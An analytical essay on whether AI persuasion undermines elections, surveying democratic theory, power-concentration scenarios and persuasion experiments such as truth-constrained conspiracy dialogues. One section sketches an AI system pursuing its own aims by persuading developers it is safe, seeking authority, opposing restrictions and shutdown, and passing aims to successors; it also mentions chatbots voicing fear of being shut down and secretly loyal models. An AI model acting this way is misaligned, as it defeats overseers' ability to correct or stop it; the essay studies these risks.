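Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally affect elections. In 1916, three-quarters of the rooms at the shore resorts were empty in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson. Achen and Bartels defended leaving out Essex County because its Democratic boss had been feuding with Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline there. They also argued that Fowler and Hall's revised town data were inaccurate, and that the effect returned once they corrected the data. Other things can also shift the vote in coastal counties, so the 27% figure does not show that the shark attacks had no effect.

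Their defense of leaving out Essex County is convincing, though adding it hardly changes the estimate. Their reply about the 27% is weak, because if the coast departs from the inland vote that often in ordinary years, the shark attacks aren't needed to explain a three-point gap in 1916. The book's larger claim about blind punishment has to rest on the droughts and the economy, and research on disasters is divided. *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* (Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) notes that some studies find that voters punish whoever is in office, and others find that they judge how well officials handled the relief. The evidence that voters take their policy views from their parties is much stronger and does not depend on the shark attacks.

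### Whether better persuasion would destroy anything

Someone who accepts the realists' evidence can reply to the worry about AI that the voter who changed sides after talking to a chatbot probably got her earlier view of housing from her old party, so she has only replaced one outside source with another.

That answer goes further than the evidence does. The studies mostly show people adopting policies from politicians they had already chosen, and Lenz found that they chose those politicians on other grounds. A persuader that could change which politicians people trust would be changing something that the parties in his panels largely did not, although party loyalty may also protect that trust. *Democracy for Realists* offers little on this. Carrol (2017) noted in a review that it hardly mentions the media and leaves out the digital revolution.

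Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro disputed the realists' picture of the public in *The Rational Public* (1992), which drew on about fifty years of American polls. Pollsters had repeated more than a thousand policy questions word for word, and on over half of them the public's overall answer showed no significant change. When opinion did move, it usually moved in an understandable direction after an event or new information. Individuals could be as erratic as Converse found while the public as a whole was steady, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out.

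Suppose 30% of voters have firm opinions and favor a measure by 60 to 40, while the other 70% toss a coin. The measure gets 53% of the vote, so the people with opinions decide it. Now suppose a persuader reduces the yes vote among the coin-tossers from 50% to 45%. The measure gets 49.5% and fails. The persuader has overruled the voters with opinions by changing the votes of 3.5% of the electorate, none of whom had a view. Even if Converse was right about individuals, an election can carry information that persuasion would destroy. Page and Shapiro themselves recognized that officials and the media could mislead the public as a whole.

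A realist could answer that stable opinions may also be manufactured, since a public that had heard the same story for fifty years would keep giving the same answers. Page and Shapiro's stronger evidence is that opinion responded sensibly to events, though people learn about most events through the kind of reports that worried Lippmann.

The political theorist Lisa Disch accepts that politicians shape what citizens want but denies that this discredits democracy. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she argues that representation helps create both citizens' preferences and the groups that hold them. For example, tenants across a city may have the same trouble with their landlords but not think of themselves as a group until a candidate campaigns on rents. The campaign has then helped create their demand for rent control, but it would be odd to say that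 the demand isn't theirs.

Disch judges whether such influence is democratic by what she calls reflexivity, meaning how far the system encourages people to object to what others say on their behalf. Tenants who dislike a candidate's plan can form a rival group or heckle at a meeting, and the candidate may have to change it. A persuasive chatbot could collect far more objections than any candidate, but a campaign might use them only to write better replies, without changing the plan. On Disch's view that would be a loss, even though the tenants never had preferences free of influence.

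It also matters how many groups manufacture the popular will. In the world that Lippmann and Schumpeter described, parties, newspapers, employers, churches and advertisers all tried to influence the public at once. A voter might have taken all her opinions from others, but nobody had chosen the whole set, and the opinions conflicted. If a single system supplied most of the public's opinions, the election result would follow its owner's plan. This difference matters even if rival groups do not cancel each other out, as long as none of them can count on getting its way.

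### What realists think elections are for

Realists still see value in elections, for reasons that don't depend on votes expressing a popular will. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), proposed asking how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage instead of asking who should rule. He thought the great merit of a democracy was that citizens can get rid of a government without bloodshed. Schumpeter defined democracy as a method in which politicians gain power through a "competitive struggle for the people's vote", and he counted throwing a government out as part of the voters' job.

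The political scientist Adam Przeworski defended democracy on even narrower grounds. "Democracy is a system in which parties lose elections," he wrote in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he asked what would happen if a coin toss chose the government, and found that even this could keep the peace, because losers accept defeat when they may win next time. Achen and Bartels meant it as a criticism when they called the choice between two evenly matched parties "essentially a coin toss", but on Przeworski's argument such an election can still keep the peace.

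Przeworski's defence of elections is weaker if the odds heavily favour one side. Suppose a defeated party values the next term in office at 100 and an attempt to seize power at 15, after accounting for the danger. If it has a 40% chance of winning the next election, waiting is worth 40, so it waits. If the governing party acquires an AI persuader that cuts this chance to 5%, waiting is worth only 5, and the losers do better by fighting. Przeworski also thought that a vote gives the losers a rough count of how many people would oppose them in a fight. They might take that count less seriously if they believed that a chatbot had persuaded half the majority to vote that way the week before.

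Przeworski and his colleagues made uncertainty part of their definition of a contested election: before the vote, there must be some chance that the incumbents will lose. A government with a decisive advantage in persuasion would remove that chance, even if ballots stayed secret, the count was honest and the opposition was free to campaign. Schumpeter's definition does not clearly exclude such a system. He ruled out competition by force but deliberately included unfair and restricted competition, because he held that perfect competition does not exist. He also accepted that democracy shades gradually into autocracy. A realist who wants elections to remove rulers therefore has to add the requirement that rulers have a real chance of losing.

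Popper's version also requires that voters be able to notice that a government is bad and hold it responsible. A recession is one of the few political outcomes that people experience directly, so a persuader would struggle to convince the unemployed that they have jobs, but it might find it easier to convince them that somebody else is to blame. Achen and Bartels themselves argue that hardship rarely hurts a government at the polls unless politicians or groups turn it into a political complaint. Nemčok et al., following up the Danish research, point out that governments could also escape punishment for welfare cuts if voters adopt whatever position their party takes on them.

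Outsiders could not easily tell when this condition had failed, because a government that keeps winning may simply be popular. When Przeworski and his colleagues classified the world's regimes in *Democracy and Development* (2000), the same party had won all of Botswana's regular elections since independence in 1966. They counted Botswana as a dictatorship because nobody could say whether the party would have left office if it had lost, but they knew they might be wrong. The party left office in 2024 after losing an election for the first time.

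## The view that the danger is unequal power over voters

Suppose two parties keep taking turns in office, as Przeworski wanted, but the owner of one chatbot decides whose turn it is. The country stays at peace, and voters rely on others for their opinions no more than they did before. This still seems wrong because one person has a say in the result that millions of others lack.

Philosophers who base democracy on equality can explain why unequal power over voters is a danger. Thomas Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, holds that democracy has value in itself because it publicly treats citizens as equals by giving each an equal say in collective decisions. An election can meet this standard even if every voter's opinions were influenced by other people.

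### Christiano on informational power

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), Christiano argues that people should have equal shares of effective political power. He accepts an inequality only if it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. He thinks that where everyone can vote, speak and stand for office, the remaining inequality lies in *informational power*. This includes the ability to work out which politicians and policies serve one's interests and idea of justice, and the ability to spread information to others. He compares a voter who lacks the first ability to someone who owns a car but can't drive it and has nowhere in mind to go.

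Most people have little time for politics, so they rely heavily on information they pick up without effort. Christiano illustrates this with a simple model of two groups. Employers, lawyers and other professionals learn about law and politics because their work requires it, and they talk to friends who do the same. Employees in simple, non-unionized jobs follow orders, learn little about politics at work and mostly have friends in the same position. These employees know less that would help them judge a political message. Christiano does not hold them responsible for this, because they may not know what they are missing.

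Spreading information costs money. Christiano cites research that campaign money comes mainly from the richest tenth of the population, who on average want less redistribution than everyone else. The people who pay for political messages therefore tend to want different policies from the people least equipped to evaluate those messages. Those who have more money and are also better equipped to evaluate messages can manipulate the rest. Christiano objects to this as an exercise of unequal power, whether or not it also leads to worse decisions.

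He was writing about targeted advertising, and he called his argument extremely speculative. He also assumed that well-informed people are hard to manipulate. A persuader that outperforms elite debaters might move the lawyer as easily as the warehouse worker. That would reduce the inequality between the two but give the persuader's owner more power over both. But a warehouse worker who can ask an assistant how a planning bill affects her rent gains some of the knowledge that the lawyer picks up at work. Whether AI makes her more or less equal depends largely on who controls the assistant.

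Christiano's remedies aim to spread power. He would require platforms to show people a range of opinions. He would also strengthen unions and give workers a say in running their firms, so that they learn about politics on the job. He mentions a proposal to give citizens vouchers that they could spend only on associations that represent them, so that those associations could pay for persuasion.

### Manipulating a group without overpowering its members

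Christiano worries about individuals who cannot evaluate what they hear. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro argue that a campaign can damage an election's legitimacy even if it leaves every individual's ability to judge largely intact.

Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. Indo-Caribbean voters tended to support one of the main parties and Afro-Caribbean voters the other. A protest movement called "Do So!" had begun after a pensioner crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, working for the mainly Indo-Caribbean party, secretly amplified the movement and encouraged young people of every background not to vote. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, later said in a sales presentation that the firm expected young Indo-Caribbeans to vote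 anyway because their parents would tell them to. He claimed a 40% difference in youth turnout and a swing of about 6%.

Nix was selling his services, so his figures deserve little trust. The opposition coalition won about 60% of the vote and 29 of 41 seats, which suggests it would have won without a six-point swing. The plan is still a useful example because it did not require deceiving anyone about the government. Nix defended the campaign as a protest against corruption, and young people may well have had good reason to protest.

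Pham and colleagues call this *emergent manipulation*, meaning manipulation of a group that cannot be reduced to manipulation of its members. They describe two forms, and "Do So!" had features of both. In stochastic manipulation, a campaign contacts a great many people expecting to change what a few of them do, which is enough for its purpose. In fragmented manipulation, a central organizer hides behind local people whom the audience already trusts. Although an individual abstainer might later endorse her decision, Pham and colleagues say the young voters as a group could not, because the campaign lowered their turnout without regard for their interest in voting.

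Some readers will doubt that a group can have an attitude toward its own decisions, but Pham and colleagues also give a more ordinary example. Every member of an assembly wants a public good, such as a clinic, and would gladly contribute to it. Vague rumors about free-riders make each member doubt that the others would contribute, so they vote the clinic down. Every member voted reasonably given what she knew, yet the assembly rejected something they all wanted. A chatbot could produce the same result by privately telling each voter about real cases of people who failed to pay their share.

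An ordinary leaflet also has the features of stochastic manipulation, as it goes to thousands of homes to change a few votes. "Do So!" differs from a leaflet in that its sponsors hid their involvement and did not care whether abstaining made sense for the people they encouraged to do it. Pham and colleagues conclude that such campaigns are a "drag" on legitimacy, which leaves open how much manipulation would void an election.

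### Why an honest monopoly could still be unjust

Suppose one company's assistant answers most voters' political questions and never tells them anything false. Before an election, the owner instructs it to present the best true arguments for one candidate and to answer questions about the other accurately but briefly. Several million people find the arguments convincing, and the candidate wins. The other candidate would have won if the owner had preferred him, so the owner's preference decided the election even though every voter had reasons for her choice.

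An owner who treated both candidates evenly would avoid this objection, but the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives grounds for another. In the republican tradition he defends, one person dominates another by having a power to interfere in her choices that she does not control, even if he never uses it. A slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes is still dominated, because she needs his permission. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that even a government that coerces its citizens does not dominate them if they share equally in controlling it.

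Telling someone the truth does not normally interfere with her choice. But the owner of the honest assistant could order it to start deceiving people tomorrow, and if nobody could detect or stop the change, voters would be relying on the owner's goodwill. In a chapter on popular influence in *On the People's Terms*, Pettit also requires that each citizen have an equal share in control that is "unconditioned and efficacious". Voters' influence is conditional if it lasts only as long as a company chooses to inform them fairly.

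Niko Kolodny, an American philosopher, criticizes republicanism and starts from social hierarchy instead. People have what he calls in *Replies* a "complaint against inferiority" when others stand above them in power, authority or unmerited regard, regardless of what those others might do next. When a society's material and symbolic frameworks place some people below others, Kolodny sees two natural remedies, depending on the source of the complaint: giving people equal influence over the frameworks, or changing the frameworks so that they no longer raise anyone above the rest. For a dominant assistant, the first might mean public control over how it handles politics, and the second breaking up the monopoly.

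The owner could appeal to Christiano's exception and argue that the assistant leaves everybody better informed, and therefore more powerful, than they would be without it. That defense works only if the public needs a monopoly to get the information. If several independent assistants, or one that outsiders could inspect, would inform people equally well, the public gains nothing from the owner's extra power.

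It is harder to explain why anyone should object to the owner but not to a popular doctor who persuades half a town to accept a vaccine, since she also has more influence than her neighbors. But the town can hear from other doctors, her critics know what she has said, and she has to win people over again each time. The owner's influence comes from a position that most voters cannot avoid or inspect. Many real cases fall between these two, and appealing to equality does not settle exactly where influence becomes domination.

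### From one victory to lasting control

Even a group with a decisive persuasive advantage would have to take further steps to keep control after an election. Barnes's 2021 report was an early attempt to trace those steps. It expected persuasive AI to help ideologies keep their followers and pass on their doctrines more faithfully. People would then have more reason to shield themselves and their children from rival systems, which could lead to stable authoritarianism or to closed communities that could not cooperate.

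In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar treats persuasion as part of a larger problem, which is that AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions. She describes three ways this could happen. Those people could seize institutions, become rich enough to influence or bypass them, or weaken everyone else's ability to understand events and organize a response. She calls the last *epistemic interference*, and it includes biased AI advisers and secrecy as well as persuasion campaigns. How the three combine depends on who has the advantage.

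#### A party or donor with a better system

Suppose a party acquires a chatbot that raises its chance of winning each election from 50% to 80%. If the elections are independent, its chance of winning five in a row rises from 3% to 33%. With a 95% chance each time, it would be 77%. Each term also lets the party appoint friendly judges, redraw districts or loosen the rules on campaign money. A donor could get similar results without holding office, by helping candidates who then pass laws that make the donor richer. Hadshar imagines lobbyists using AI to tailor their approach to each member of Congress, offering money and superhuman help in the next campaign.

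The party could still lose its advantage. Rivals might acquire an equally good chatbot, courts might strike down the new election rules, and the party's own politicians might rebel against a donor who dictated their positions. A recession might turn voters against the party despite the chatbot. This kind of advantage is probably the easiest to reverse, as long as the losing side can still organize, campaign and get an honest count. The danger is that the party will change election rules before its rivals catch up.

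#### An incumbent government

Unlike a party, a government can order companies to cooperate. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, authoritarian states press companies to use assistants and companion chatbots to instill the official ideology. Schools use AI tutors for the same purpose, and researchers study over several years which tactics work. Democratic governments in the scenario require assistants to pass on official guidance about elections and about which sources to trust. The requirement could begin as a reasonable precaution, but a later government would inherit the power to decide what the guidance said.

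A government that persuades well enough to keep winning could gradually replace the judges and officials who might restrain it. It would still depend on the public, though. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and that soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work and produced most of the tax revenue, a government would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil money, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

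Norway is a hopeful exception. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said the country may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But she said oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states, so Norway may depend on oil too little to test whether strong institutions protect democracy from oil wealth.

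Courts, regional governments, the opposition and disobedient officials could all check a persuasive incumbent. While elections still decide who governs, even very long rule is reversible, as when Botswana's governing party was voted out after 58 years. Once a government has automated its police and army, losing the public's support may no longer have any consequences for it, and citizens would have few ways left to force a change.

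#### A company that runs a widely used assistant

A company may only need to keep voters and politicians from turning against it, since it does not have to win an election. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI that gains seats on a US government council overseeing all AI development and supplies the council's advisers and security systems. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, economic models generated for the council predict collapse if he goes ahead. Citizens ask their own AI assistants, most of which run on models from the two companies, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The president's proposal fails with little notice.

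This kind of influence would be hard to see in election results, because an issue that nobody campaigns on changes few votes. Barnes imagined a more open version, in which companies facing regulation have their companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, doubted that people would be so trusting, since most would expect ChatGPT to be biased about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people once had similar reasons to dismiss whatever they read on the internet, but learned to trust some of it. She agreed that blatant bias might drive users away, but worried more about bias too slight to make them leave. She also thought that the assistants used by journalists and the Supreme Court might matter more than those used by the general public.

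Competitors, whistleblowers, outside auditors and antitrust regulators could all interfere with the company, and a government can usually overpower a company. Users can undo much of the damage by switching to another assistant. Correcting the bias becomes harder if the company's models are also used to write news summaries, advise regulators and carry out audits, because the people who might notice the bias would be using the company's own tools to look for it.

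#### An AI system pursuing aims of its own

An AI system could also use persuasion for ends that no human chose. It might convince its developers that it was safe, persuade officials to give it more authority, and encourage users to oppose restrictions on it. Hadshar considers a more extreme possibility, in which a group with a very large lead in AI uses superhuman strategy and persuasion to get others to give up power. A system acting for itself could try the same. It could also try to pass its aims on to its successors, much as Hadshar fears that a company executive might make each generation of models secretly loyal to him.

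Developers could interrupt the system by retraining it or shutting it down if they noticed in time and it had not persuaded them to leave it alone. Other AI systems might expose it, though not if they shared its aims. If it gained control of the economy and the military, this would probably be the hardest outcome to reverse. Human dictators die and their subordinates sometimes desert them, but neither would happen to a system that could copy itself.

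Kolodny's complaint does not fit this case well, because it concerns how people rank against one another, and no person would rank above the rest. Pettit's account fits better if an AI system counts as an agent, since everyone would live under a power they did not control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system schemed against them. Companies, governments and individuals would hand more work and decisions to AI because it was better or cheaper, and those who refused would lose out to those who did not. People might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and AI companions and personalized media would shape what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become effectively irreversible, because wealth, culture and state power influence one another, so losing control of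 one makes it harder to keep control of the others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this kind of story leaves out conflict. He argues that it includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and that societies facing such changes would interpret them, argue about them and mobilize against them. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, especially early on, when workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. It is less reassuring about the later stages, because Kulveit and colleagues predict that people would lose those means of resistance.

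### Whether persuasion adds much to money and force

Rich people and media owners already have far more influence than other citizens, yet most people do not conclude that their elections are worthless. One objection is therefore that someone who accepts a billionaire's newspaper has no grounds for rejecting a billionaire's chatbot. Christiano would reply that the newspaper is a problem too. His argument began with the unequal funding of campaigns and media, and he wants to reduce that inequality whether or not AI makes it worse. But this reply makes the legitimacy of existing elections a matter of degree and gives no special reason to fear AI.

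Hadshar does offer a special reason, which is her concern that future AI will remove the need for other people's cooperation. Amazon needs about 1.5 million workers, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to recruit people, who can refuse. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

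The same is true of political campaigns. A party that wants to speak to a million voters in person needs thousands of volunteers, and some of them will go home if they find the message dishonest or cruel. A chatbot that follows instructions removes this check. Chatbots could also help groups that have never had enough skilled people. Barnes noted that journalists, academics and other professionals in the United States lean left, and that AI might make up for a shortage of talent on the populist side. If everyone could afford AI persuasion, it might make influence more equal, so Hadshar's argument depends on the best systems staying in a few hands. She expects them to, because the rich can buy more computing power and developers may keep their most capable models to themselves.

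A more damaging objection is that persuasion may be a minor route to power. Someone who controls an army or most of the economy does not need to win arguments, because they can use force or buy what they want. Hadshar herself writes that epistemic interference alone probably won't lead to extreme concentration of power. Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that escape human control, and Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the loss of human labor.

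Hadshar answers that persuasion makes the other routes easier. She points to coups in which a few battalions took over a country by controlling information well enough to convince everyone, including the rest of the army, that they had already won. Almost everybody has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, so anyone seeking such power benefits from keeping people confused, divided or distracted. Courts, rival elites and defectors can interrupt a takeover only if they recognize it and expect others to join them. A persuader that delayed them for a year or two might matter a great deal, even if it never changed an election result.

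## When a persuaded vote is still the voter's own

A voter who learns from a chatbot that a new bridge will cost twice what she thought, and votes against it for that reason, has changed her mind but still used her own judgment. Noggle (2021) explains in *Manipulation in Politics* that rational persuasion preserves a person's autonomy because it helps her match her choices to the facts and to what she values most. Whether a persuaded vote is still the voter's own therefore depends on how the persuader changed her mind, and in particular on whether it manipulated her.

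### What counts as manipulation

Suppose thirty cities have tried the housing plan that a party proposes. Rents fell in eleven of them and rose in nineteen. The party's chatbot tells a voter that rents fell in twelve cities, mistakenly including one where they rose, and doesn't mention the other eighteen. She questions it closely, finds the answers sensible and switches to the party. If she had seen all thirty results, she would not have switched.

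Chatbots can use true statements to create a false impression, which is called *paltering*. A fact-checker who takes the claims one at a time will find little to correct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model, which was told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet most of what GPT-4o told people in support of them was accurate. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in the theories a little.

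Philosophers disagree about whether the housing chatbot manipulated the voter. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This is a broad version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising is supposed to do. The voter reflected and asked questions, which suggests that the chatbot did not manipulate them. But Sunstein also says that honest persuaders present facts and reasons in a "sufficiently fair and neutral way", and the chatbot hardly did so when it listed successes and left out failures. The answer depends on what counts as "sufficiently", which Sunstein deliberately left vague.

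The philosopher Allen Wood's definition of manipulation, as Christiano quotes it, requires the manipulator to undercut or subvert the target's rational abilities. The chatbot probably didn't do this, since the voter reasoned as well as she usually does, though from a bad sample. A campaign that frightened her until she couldn't think clearly would fit Wood's definition better. Christiano objects that manipulators often exploit an existing weakness in people's reasoning without damaging it.

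Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. He imagines a candidate who cares only about global warming and knows she cannot win on it. She adopts whatever other positions are popular, argues for them well, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin allows that the popular positions were correct. Her voters had good reasons and acted on them, but she still seems to have manipulated them.

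The candidate's fault may lie in her attitude. According to a definition that Christiano bases on work by Christian Coons and Michael Weber, manipulators don't care whether the target reaches a belief in a justified way. Klenk defends a similar view in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, on which manipulators are negligent because they don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. If the party chose its twelve cities only because they win votes, it manipulated the voter on both views. But a party equally careless about the truth would also count as a manipulator if the plan had worked in all thirty cities. Christiano would call such a party manipulative but doubts that it would have manipulated anyone. He also points out that some manipulators aren't indifferent, because they would rather have given good reasons and regret that these would not have worked. The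 definition would also condemn a great deal of ordinary politics, since campaigns routinely pick arguments by how well they poll.

Christiano proposes that A wrongfully manipulates B when A influences her through flawed reasoning, knowing this will work because B cannot see the flaw or cannot fix it. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw B would have chosen something A did not want. The housing case fits this account well. The voter mistakenly treated the twelve cities as typical, the party was counting on that mistake, and she would otherwise have voted against it. If the plan had worked everywhere, she would have been right to treat those cities as typical, and the party would have had no mistake to exploit.

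But perhaps nobody knew. The party may have told its system only to win votes, and the system may have found by trial and error that lists of successes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several responses to such cases. Some philosophers hold that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and another option is to blame designers who took too little care. Christiano's broader notion of manipulation in politics covers anyone who starts such a process and at least welcomes the damage to people's reasoning. However, he exempts cases where the target had every means of avoiding manipulation and was reckless or foolish. The party could say that the voter only had to ask how many cities had tried the plan, but that seems harsh on someone who had no reason to suspect that the list was incomplete.

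In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement manipulative, regardless of what anyone knew or intended, if it tends to move people away from the choice they would endorse after seeing all the relevant available information and having enough time to think. The chatbot moved the housing voter away from that choice, but not her neighbor, who would have backed the plan even after seeing all thirty results. It told both of them about the same twelve cities and hid the other results.

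This definition is probably the most useful one for judging an election, because the authority of the result depends more on what happened to the voters than on how guilty the campaign was. Under it, though, nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether manipulation took place.

### Would the voter endorse the process?

One way to test a persuaded vote is to tell the voter how the persuasion worked and see whether she still accepts it. Sunstein writes that the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. The housing voter would learn that the chatbot was instructed to win her vote, that it left out the failures, and that it would have attacked the same plan for a different client. She might not mind, since she knew it was the party's chatbot and expected it to favor the party. If she feels cheated, there is reason to doubt that the vote was fully hers.

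This test can detect manipulation that leaves no false belief behind. In another of Gorin's examples, someone who plans to tell you a big lie spends two months earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell it. Everything he told you was true, and you had good reason to believe it. If you later read his journal, you would still conclude that he had been manipulating you. The owner of an AI assistant could do the same on a larger scale by keeping it scrupulously helpful for a year so that users would believe it in the week before an election.

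The test's weakness is that people can endorse almost anything. Cohen's Stoic slaves endorsed the way they had trained their own desires. A convert who loves her new party may forgive whatever brought her to it, and a suspicious voter may resent a campaign for testing fifty versions of a message, even if the message was true and complete. Sunstein uses the word "justified" to exclude unreasonable reactions, but applying it requires an independent standard for when a voter has been wronged. The obvious candidate is whether she would have reached the same view if she had seen the whole case.

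### Would the view survive the best opposing case?

The political scientist James Fishkin, whom Noggle quotes, says a message has manipulated someone when it changes her views in a way she would not accept if she thought about it in "good conditions". A natural test is to give her the strongest case for the other side and time to consider it.

Costello and colleagues did something close to this. After a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell 19 points on a 100-point scale, to about 6 points below its level before either conversation. The views that the AI had created mostly did not last. But participants learned of the deception and heard the rebuttal together, so it is unclear which changed their minds. The correction also came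 immediately, while a real voter might hear the other side weeks later or not at all.

A strong enough persuader on the opposing side could also dislodge a sound view. Suppose a voter talks to B's chatbot on Monday and A's on Tuesday, and votes for A. If she had talked to them in the opposite order, she would have voted for B. Neither view survives the opposing case, but this shows only that she sides with whichever chatbot she talks to last. It would be fairer to give her both cases at once, with the underlying facts and time to review everything. These are roughly the conditions in Tarsney's definition.

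Even that version is too strict as a condition for a valid vote. Plenty of people have backed one party for forty years without ever hearing a good argument against it, and nobody proposes to discard their ballots. Tarsney's definition suggests a better standard, which is whether a persuader moves people toward or away from the views they would hold if they were informed. Suppose 30 of 100 voters support the housing plan now, and 40 would support it after seeing all thirty results. A chatbot that raises support to 45 brings the total closer to the informed level, while one that raises it to 60 moves it further away. Even if the total moves closer, the wrong people might have switched.

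Tarsney proposes measuring AI systems by comparing what people think before an exchange, after it, and once they are properly informed. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work per model. Researchers could test a few important systems this way, but election officials could not check every campaign.

### Could the persuader have moved her the other way?

If the chatbot could have talked the voter out of the housing plan as easily as it talked her into it, then its instructions explain her vote better than anything about housing. Costello and colleagues found this kind of symmetry in their first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.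 Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories than at debunking them. It raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. This was partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, but a smaller gap remained when it did as instructed. The instruction may help less in elections, because conspiracy theories are mostly false, while both sides of an argument about housing can usually find plenty of true claims to support them.

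A persuader can change how well votes reflect what voters favored beforehand. Suppose 100 people vote, of whom 50 initially favor A and 50 favor B. The persuader argues for B, a share *s* of A's supporters switch, and nobody switches to A. B then receives 50 votes from its original supporters and 50 × *s* from converts, so the chance that a B voter favored B beforehand is 50/(50 + 50*s*), or 1/(1 + *s*).

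| Share of opponents who switch (*s*) | B's vote if the persuader argues for B | B's vote if it argues equally well for A | Chance that a B voter favored B beforehand, when it argues for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 91% |
| 0.48 | 74% | 26% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 53% |

The middle row is based on the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI won over 48% of opponents. The row unrealistically assumes that every opponent has such a conversation and votes accordingly.

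Without seeing any ballots, an observer would give each voter a 50% chance of having favored B before the campaign. At *s* = 0.1, a vote for B raises that chance to 91%, so it is still good evidence of the voter's original preference. At *s* = 0.9, it raises the chance only to 53%, and if all of A's original supporters switched, a vote for B would provide no evidence. Only people who started with A still vote for it, so a vote for A remains perfect evidence.

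An individual vote can be good evidence of what that voter originally wanted even when the result is poor evidence of what the electorate wanted. In the first row, most B voters had favored B all along, but the persuader still chose the winner because the electorate began evenly divided. An analyst who knew *s* could calculate the original split from the result. Nobody knows *s* after a real election, so nobody can tell a candidate who won 55% with a persuader's help from one who had that much support from the start.

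The formula measures how much a vote reveals about the voter's earlier view, not whether she had good reason to change it. Suppose a chatbot proves that candidate A took bribes, and 90% of A's supporters abandon him. The figure drops to 53%, even though those voters had good reason to switch. If only 10% switch, all because of a forged recording, the figure is still a high 91%, even though everyone who switched was deceived. The earlier views may not deserve special respect either, since Lenz found that many voters took theirs from a party.

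Telling these cases apart also requires knowing how many of B's supporters would have switched if the persuader had argued for A. In the bribery case, perhaps almost none would have, because no honest argument for A would be as strong. The table assumes that the same share would switch in either direction. If so, B's victory provides very little evidence about whether B was the better choice.

A voter whom a chatbot could have persuaded either way may still have reasoned well. On a closely balanced question, such as whether to build homes on a park, true and relevant considerations might lead a fair-minded person to either side. The voter might be content with how the chatbot persuaded her and keep her view after hearing the other case. Someone who thinks a vote must express the voter's own judgment could accept her vote as hers, but someone worried about unequal power would still object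 if the chatbot's owner had chosen which side millions of people like her took.

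## How persuasive AI is in controlled experiments

To measure how persuasive a chatbot is, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have some of them talk with an AI that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. The other participants have no conversation, or chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Researchers assign people to these groups at random, so the difference between the groups' average final answers is the effect of the persuasion. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement rose from, say, 40 to 50. It doesn't mean that 10% of participants switched sides, since someone who moves from 10 to 20 is still an opponent. Researchers can measure separately how many opponents a chatbot wins over.

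### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, which took about nine minutes.

Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Two US studies had suggested otherwise. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

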